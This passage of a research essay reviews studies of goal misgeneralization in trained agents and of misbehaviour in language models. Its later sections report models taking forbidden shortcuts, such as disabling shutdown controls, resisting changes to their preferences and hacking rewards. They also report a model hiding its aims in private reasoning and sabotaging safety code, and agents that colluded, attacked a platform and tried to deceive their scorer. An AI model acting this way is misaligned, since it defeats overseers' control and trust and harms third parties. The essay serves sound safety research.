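The agent in the first row sees far fewer levels, but has the strongest reason to learn about coins. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, a separating level removes the proxy from the training-compatible goal set, while another level with the coin at the end removes nothing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. It also notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal knowledge takes the agent's goal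 as given, so an agent can understand its surroundings thoroughly and still pursue the proxy.

### When separating levels are rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce an agent that follows a proxy instead of the intended goal. Because training never finds the perfect agent, they assume it stops at one whose average score is within ε of the best. If the share of levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than ε, some agent that follows the proxy everywhere meets that standard. With one such level in a thousand, this agent loses at most a thousandth of a point per level on average.

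The loss can be much larger after training. If 95% of the levels the agent then meets separate the goals, and following the proxy loses more than 0.8 in each of those, the agent's average falls more than 0.76 short of the best possible. The theorem shows only that this can happen; whether it does depends on which of the acceptable agents training tends to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this in three kinds of maze. Cheese usually lay in the top left corner in the first and on a dish in the second. The third had keys and chests, usually with more chests than keys. They varied the share of levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that followed the proxy until that share reached about 10% in the first and third mazes and about 1% in the second.

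These thresholds vary with the agent's input and the length of training. In the mazes with a dish, the researchers had made the dish easier to notice by encoding its position in six layers of the agent's input, while the cheese had only one. When the dish also had just one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few separating levels. Longer training also helped a little. With one separating level in a thousand, agents gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. With fewer, training for 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieved in 200 million.

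### Training on the levels where the agent falls shortest

A designer can make rare levels count for more by choosing training levels according to regret, here the difference between the best possible average score on a level and the agent's own. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those.

Suppose one level in a thousand has the coin somewhere other than the end. One agent always runs to the right without mistakes and gets no reward on that level. Another goes for the coin on every level but is slightly clumsy, so it loses 0.01 reward on each one.

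| Agent | Average regret over all levels | Regret on its worst level |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the coin, never makes a mistake | 0.001 | 1 |
| Seeks the coin, slightly clumsy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training favours the first agent because its average score is higher. Minimax regret training favours the second because the adversary can keep choosing the one level where ignoring the coin matters, for as long as an agent ignores it.

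Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average score is within ε of the best on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. An agent that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero, and an agent within ε of it loses at most ε on any level. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's error, and it also weakens if the agent sees only part of the level.

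The guarantee applies to scores, so it distinguishes between goals only when they lead to different scores in the available levels. If every coin in those levels is yellow, an agent that seeks yellow objects could also satisfy the guarantee.

An adversary that selected levels for low scores instead of high regret would not work as well, because it would favour unsolvable levels. An unsolvable level has no regret, since even the best agent scores zero there. When the researchers tried selecting for low scores in the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept had unreachable cheese.

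### Results and remaining failures

In practice, the adversary can't search every possible level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one method that stores high-regret levels and reuses them, and another that also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Both usually chose separating levels much more often than random sampling did. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When the editing method could use the exact best score for each level, it did well in all three kinds of maze, even with one separating level in 100,000.

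Designers rarely know that score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that calculating exact regret requires the best possible agent, so practical methods estimate it. One estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from its highest score so far. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but wastes time on keys and always opens just one. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is about 2. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests mazes.

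Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, likewise found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and that larger environments make the problem worse. Their own estimate did better, especially in larger environments. Other methods choose levels that the agent solves only some of the time. These methods could miss a proxy goal the agent has already learned, because they would exclude levels the agent always fails by pursuing that proxy.

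The adversary also has to find a separating level. When no training level separated the goals, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. Some agents that did well overall still failed at a few cheese positions when the researchers tested 122 of them in a single maze.

A further assumption is that the reward is correct in rare levels. Suppose a faulty sensor rewards the coin robot for touching a painting of a coin in one maze. A robot that ignores the painting has high regret there, so the adversary will keep choosing that maze until the robot learns to touch paintings. Training more on rare levels therefore also amplifies any errors in their rewards. Even if every reward is correct, no level can rule out that the robot wants reward itself.

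If a designer has levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, but no rewards for those levels, a person may be able to indicate which goal is intended. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins and no reward. Their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for coins and one for the end of the level, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of moved coins, up from 59.13%. An agent that tried to satisfy both candidates without asking a person collected 65.42%.

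### Two training goals in sequence

In CoinRun, the intended goal stays the same throughout training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when it changes. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze in every episode. They earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The goal was one of 12 objects, each with one of three colours and one of four shapes.

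Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of eight second goals, giving 96 more. The main analysis covers all 108 agents. For the tests, they placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

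Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects. An agent could have chosen red crosses over blue rings, blue rings over black diamonds and black diamonds over red crosses. To check, Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo system from chess. In that system, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs predicted its preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. This average covers almost 300 agents, including others that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

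The agents reached their preferred objects in new mazes from different starting points, which is evidence of goals in the behavioural sense. But the goals were not always the ones training had rewarded. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds favoured red over the diamond shape. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most.

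Agents also kept preferences from their first goal. Those trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the second goal's new feature less. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals could therefore change the result if they shared a feature, but otherwise made little difference.

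### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with ten hidden numbers, which determine how much an agent values each of the ten colours and shapes. An object's value v is the sum for its colour and shape. If the agent can go for that object or for nothing, the chance that it goes for the object is

e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training on an object raises its value toward a fixed target and splits the increase between the object's features. The fitted model's target is about 1.43, which gives an 81% chance.

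Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond raises the values of red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to red and cross.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
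| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

In the second row, diamonds keep their value although they no longer earn reward, and crosses end up with half the value they have in the first row. Psychologists who study animal learning call the second effect blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that sounds with the light.

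In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. With the fitted parameters and values starting at zero, crosses get about two thirds of the value when an agent trains on red crosses, but diamonds get only about 44% when it trains on red diamonds.

The model uses the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. The table compares its prediction error with the errors of simpler versions. For the last column, Brown and Young fitted each model only to agents with one goal, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two.

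| Model | All agents | One goal to two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the latest goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing both goals greatly improves the predictions, and adding their order helps only a little more. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092, so the model still misses part of the pattern.

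### Why two goals are not broad training

Agents trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. The simplified model predicts this, since total value rises from 1 to 2 as the number of features goes from two to four. But some of the agents with two features had only one stage of training, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference. Comparing only agents with two stages would rule that out. The agents may also have become less selective, since the main group never had to ignore an object during training.

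The first goal may have persisted for the same reason. When an agent moved on from blue diamonds to red crosses, blue diamonds stopped earning reward, but they also disappeared from the mazes. The agent lost no reward by still wanting them, so the second stage did not favor wanting only red crosses over wanting both. In Brown and Young's model, an unrewarded object in the maze can lower the value of its own features during training, so including both objects in a maze could weaken the old preference.

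Training on hundreds of errands differs from Brown and Young's experiment because the errands are mixed together, an instruction tells the agent which one to do, and the target of one errand is often a distraction in the next. An agent that kept pursuing blue diamonds would lose reward whenever the instruction named something else. Their agents received no instructions, so the experiment can't show whether old goals persist in an agent that has learned to switch between them.

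Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and ran the training once for each sequence of goals. The preference for shape over colour probably reflects the type of network, and other types may favour different features. All the networks had 4.8 million parameters, so it is unknown whether a smaller network would keep more or fewer of its old preferences as the number of goals grew.

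## What do language models trained on many tasks show?

Language models are the broadest generalists anyone has trained. A single model can translate a contract, repair a program and explain a proof. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, and then usually apply reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The effects of breadth are harder to isolate in these models than in any other generalists, because a broader model is usually also larger, trained on more text, and given more training in how its assistant character should behave.

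Suppose a model argues against being switched off halfway through a task. Each of these differences could explain it:

| What varies | Why the model might argue against shutdown |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Staying on helped with nearly every training task |
| Scale | A larger model can work out that shutdown would leave the task unfinished |
| Human text | People, and machines in fiction, usually object to dying |
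| Character training | Developers rewarded an assistant that sees tasks through |

The main studies compare finished models, or successive stages of one model's training, so they don't isolate the effect of breadth. To do that, a developer would have to train models of the same size, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, with the same text and the same character training.

### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

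Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether 23 language models had preferences that fit together. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They then showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, several times, and fitted the formula

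P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the result to a probability. If μ is 1 for x and 0 for y, and both σs are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time. With the same μs but both σs at 0.3, it picks x about 99% of the time.

The formula fitted better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1% of triples, compared with 25% for a model that answered at random. More capable models also assigned gambles values closer to the average value of their outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

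However, consistency is a weak sign of having goals. A model that ranked descriptions by how cheerful they sounded would have no cycles in its rankings. Brown and Young's maze agents ranked objects consistently after training on only one or two goals, so consistent preferences don't require broad training either.

How the question is asked also affects the result. When answers are averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent. A model that answers "A" automatically 60% of the time and otherwise follows a firm preference appears to choose its preferred option only 70% of the time. Larger models may therefore look more decisive partly because the order of the options influences them less. The format also has no option for expressing indifference.

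The most widely quoted results compare how a model values the lives of different groups of people. For these, Mazeika and colleagues also fitted the utility of N lives as a × ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But such exchange rates are very sensitive to a, which measures how much the model's answers depend on the number of lives. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is 1.26 when a is 1 and 10 when a is 0.1. A model that mostly ignored the number of lives could therefore appear to have extreme priorities.

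Mazeika and colleagues tested more directly for instrumental tendencies. They wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings. If one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%, a model that values the starts only as means should value them in proportion to those chances. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

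Models moderately preferred outcomes that would give them non-coercive power, but this preference didn't grow with capability. More capable models disliked coercive power more, with some exceptions. Both results count against a simple link between general competence and wanting power. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, as theories of goal preservation predict. These results don't show what a model would do to get or avoid these outcomes.

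More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this comes from overlapping training text. If so, the models may have learned many of their preferences from the same human writers.

Some evidence suggests that a model's preferences affect its answers to questions that aren't about those preferences. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described asking Anthropic's model Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This is better evidence of a persistent preference than a choice between two options, because nobody had asked Claude what it preferred.

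### Do models fail in the same way each time?

A model with a stable unintended goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent failures are by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose two agents each pass half of their attempts at a pair of tasks:

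| Agent | Passes task 1 | Passes task 2 | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same task | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Fails unpredictably | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split each model's answers to the same question at the median length. The longer answers were still less consistent, although both halves were about equally accurate.

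As models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Part of that trend may come from the measure itself. On a single pass-or-fail test that a model passes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so error-incoherence, the ratio of the two, is p. If a model's pass rate improves from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even if its few remaining failures all have the same cause.

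Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is evidence against Soares's expectation that skill at long tasks comes with reliable pursuit of one outcome. But an agent can have one goal and still get inconsistent results, as a coin-seeking robot with slippery wheels would. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives matched the intended ones. They worry that where a badly specified objective differs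 from the intended one, the mismatch would come to cause most of the errors that very capable models make.

The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues because a model can consistently give the same one-letter answer and still behave incoherently in a task that takes hundreds of steps. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. With bias² and variance both at 0.2, averaging four answers would lower error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Agents that can check and repeat their work may therefore behave more consistently than single attempts suggest.

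### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power?

He, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called InstrumentalEval to find out whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models tuned on human feedback. It has 76 written scenarios about behavior such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also differ in other ways.

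*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the 76 scenarios at 16 stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally to earn reward for answers a program could check. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

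| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Between the first and last rows, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger version of the model, the rate of instrumental responses fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct mathematics and code does little to encourage a model to seek resources or survival.

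The rise and fall depend heavily on GPT-4o's judgement. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0% of responses after imitation and 88.2% at the end. GPT-4o left the same shares of responses unflagged, so agreement would have been just as high if Gemini had flagged nothing. The average gap between the two judges' scores at these stages also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored every response zero. The second judge therefore gives little independent support for the trend.

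The scenarios have weaknesses too. In one, the AI is asked how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". In another, it is told that the boss may replace it and cares only about results. A model that describes a hidden plan may just be answering the question. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches a plan. If later versions reasoned longer, some of the final drop could come from this limit.

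*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests, including the one by He and colleagues, as isolated and often qualitative. It proposes looking instead for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated system unless the model itself is that system.

### What agents do when a shortcut is useful

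*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models' actions instead of their written plans. It gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included spending another team's budget, disabling the controls that would shut a machine down, and leaving hidden notes for later sessions. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

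The conditions show when they did so. Each row covers 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

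The two conditions that permitted the shortcut provide the control that most tests of power-seeking lack. If models valued money, access or survival for their own sake, they should have taken the permitted shortcut even when it didn't help with the task. They almost never did, which suggests that they used these things as means to complete the task. But the test covers only short tasks and might miss a weak preference.

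The last row concerns how models rank competing demands. When the official route was blocked, a model could either finish the task or obey the rule. In one case, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the runs with shortcuts and confirmed that 83 were attempts to complete the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first.

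Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. All ten models were broad generalists, so breadth alone doesn't determine how a model ranks its task against a rule. Simple instructions also changed the ranking. In a follow-up on blocked tasks, the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs without a reminder of the policy and 4 of 18 with one.

Some models may have behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested. The researchers found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 runs, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

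### How narrow training spreads

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on everything else, which can't happen to a specialist with no other training. Evans and others further trained a helpful assistant on examples in which it wrote code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give malicious advice, deceive users and sometimes praise the Nazis, although none of this was in the new examples. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

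Evans told Qureshi his leading explanation, which is that training changes the character the model plays. Human writing contains few people who secretly sabotage code but are kind and honest in everything else. Generally malicious people are more familiar. Suppose the model's earlier training makes a generally malicious character 100 times as likely as the narrow saboteur. Both would write the flawed code, so no number of such examples changes those odds.

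Qureshi suggested a related explanation, that training can reach a broad change more easily than a narrow one. Evans found the argument from character plausible but said nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours. A model can learn to write bad code only when asked for code, and it is not fully clear why training often produces the broader change.

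Training a model on examples that are harmful only under a specific condition can limit how far the harmful behavior spreads. In another experiment, Evans's team trained a model on recipes that included something harmful only if they contained seafood. The model then behaved normally on most subjects. When asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

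The normal recipes work like the CoinRun levels in which the coin isn't at the end. If a generally malicious assistant would write a harmless recipe only 10% of the time, each normal recipe divides the odds that the assistant is generally malicious by ten. Two normal recipes would reduce odds of 100 to 1 to even. But nothing in the data distinguished an assistant that poisons seafood from one that is malicious about anything related to the sea, and the model learned the broader disposition. More varied examples therefore narrowed the unwanted disposition only where they distinguished broader versions of it from narrower ones.

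Training a model on data that contains no bad behaviour can still make it behave badly. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer, which together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and to express Hitler's political aims. It could do this only because its broad earlier training had included text about Hitler.

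Corrective training may hide such changes without removing them. Evans's team found that models that seemed almost entirely safe in ordinary tests could misbehave again when a prompt resembled the original bad examples. Evans said the effect of model size isn't well understood, but that larger models don't seem immune.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic found that a fault that can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning can spread in a similar way. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks, which researchers call reward hacking, and then became misaligned more broadly. Evans described how, when asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When Anthropic had the model work on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

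The private reasoning suggests that cheating on one kind of task had produced a general desire for reward. The sabotage fits this explanation less well, because it isn't clear how sabotage would earn reward. One might expect it from a model playing an untrustworthy AI, a character that also appears in human writing. Evans thinks most of a model's purposeful behaviour comes from the character it plays, but that reward hacking may be a sign of some motivation to earn reward that is not fully part of that character.

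These experiments complicate the comparison between specialists and generalists, because the coin robot learns its narrow task from scratch, while these models learned theirs after training on text about almost every subject. The order of training matters, since a few thousand similar examples can change how a broadly trained model behaves on subjects the examples never mention. Counting the training tasks wouldn't reveal this effect, because adding one task barely changes the count.

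### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and private reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

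The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. The agents worked out how to produce the right string without using the flaw, but they believed that a second AI would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They put much of their joint effort into learning about this scorer and finding ways to deceive it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the string.

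METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
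| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators concluded that the agents were more interested in understanding the scorer than in stealing answers, which supports the idea that they were seeking a score. An agent that only wanted to follow its instructions would have had no reason to disguise a forbidden solution, and could have reported that the task was impossible. The agents also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

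Their persistence is also evidence that failures on long tasks can be consistent. Hundreds of agents kept returning to the same unintended aim for days, despite many failed attempts. But they did so by sharing results and dividing up the work, whereas Hägele and colleagues tested models that worked alone.

Wanting information about a scorer is an instrumental tendency that can serve different goals. An agent might study the scorer because it wants a high score for its own sake, because it wants to finish what it has started and takes a passing score as the sign that it has finished, or because it wants to please whoever set the test. Similarly, in the behavioral selection model, a desire for reward is only one of several motives that could earn high reward in training.

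Some agents acted as if they cared about more than their own scores. Several risked failing their tasks to gather information for the others. One left behind a way to send information after its run ended, and reasoned that doing so would be altruistic. Other agents sacrificed little. One that agreed to end its run early had already concluded that its chance of passing was close to zero. OpenAI had also trained some agents to collaborate, which could have made them more likely to help.

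The 700 agents are not independent pieces of evidence, because about 95% of those in the attack were copies of one research model and they read the same messages. OpenAI called that model highly persistent and did not intend to release it. The 100 agents in the table all joined at the same stage of the attack. An AI model did the classifying, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and copies of that model made up the other 5% of the attackers.

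Nobody gave the same impossible tasks to an equally skilled agent trained only on cybersecurity, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The attack could therefore reflect broad training, heavy reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores, or a test that many agents could pass only by cheating.

A developer could separate some of these explanations by giving copies of the model impossible tasks in a sealed environment, with no way to communicate. The developer would truthfully tell some copies that nobody will score their work, and others that an honest report of failure will earn full marks. If the model believes this and wants a score, it should lose interest when nobody is scoring and report failure when that earns full marks. If it wants to finish the task by any means, it should keep trying to cheat in both cases.
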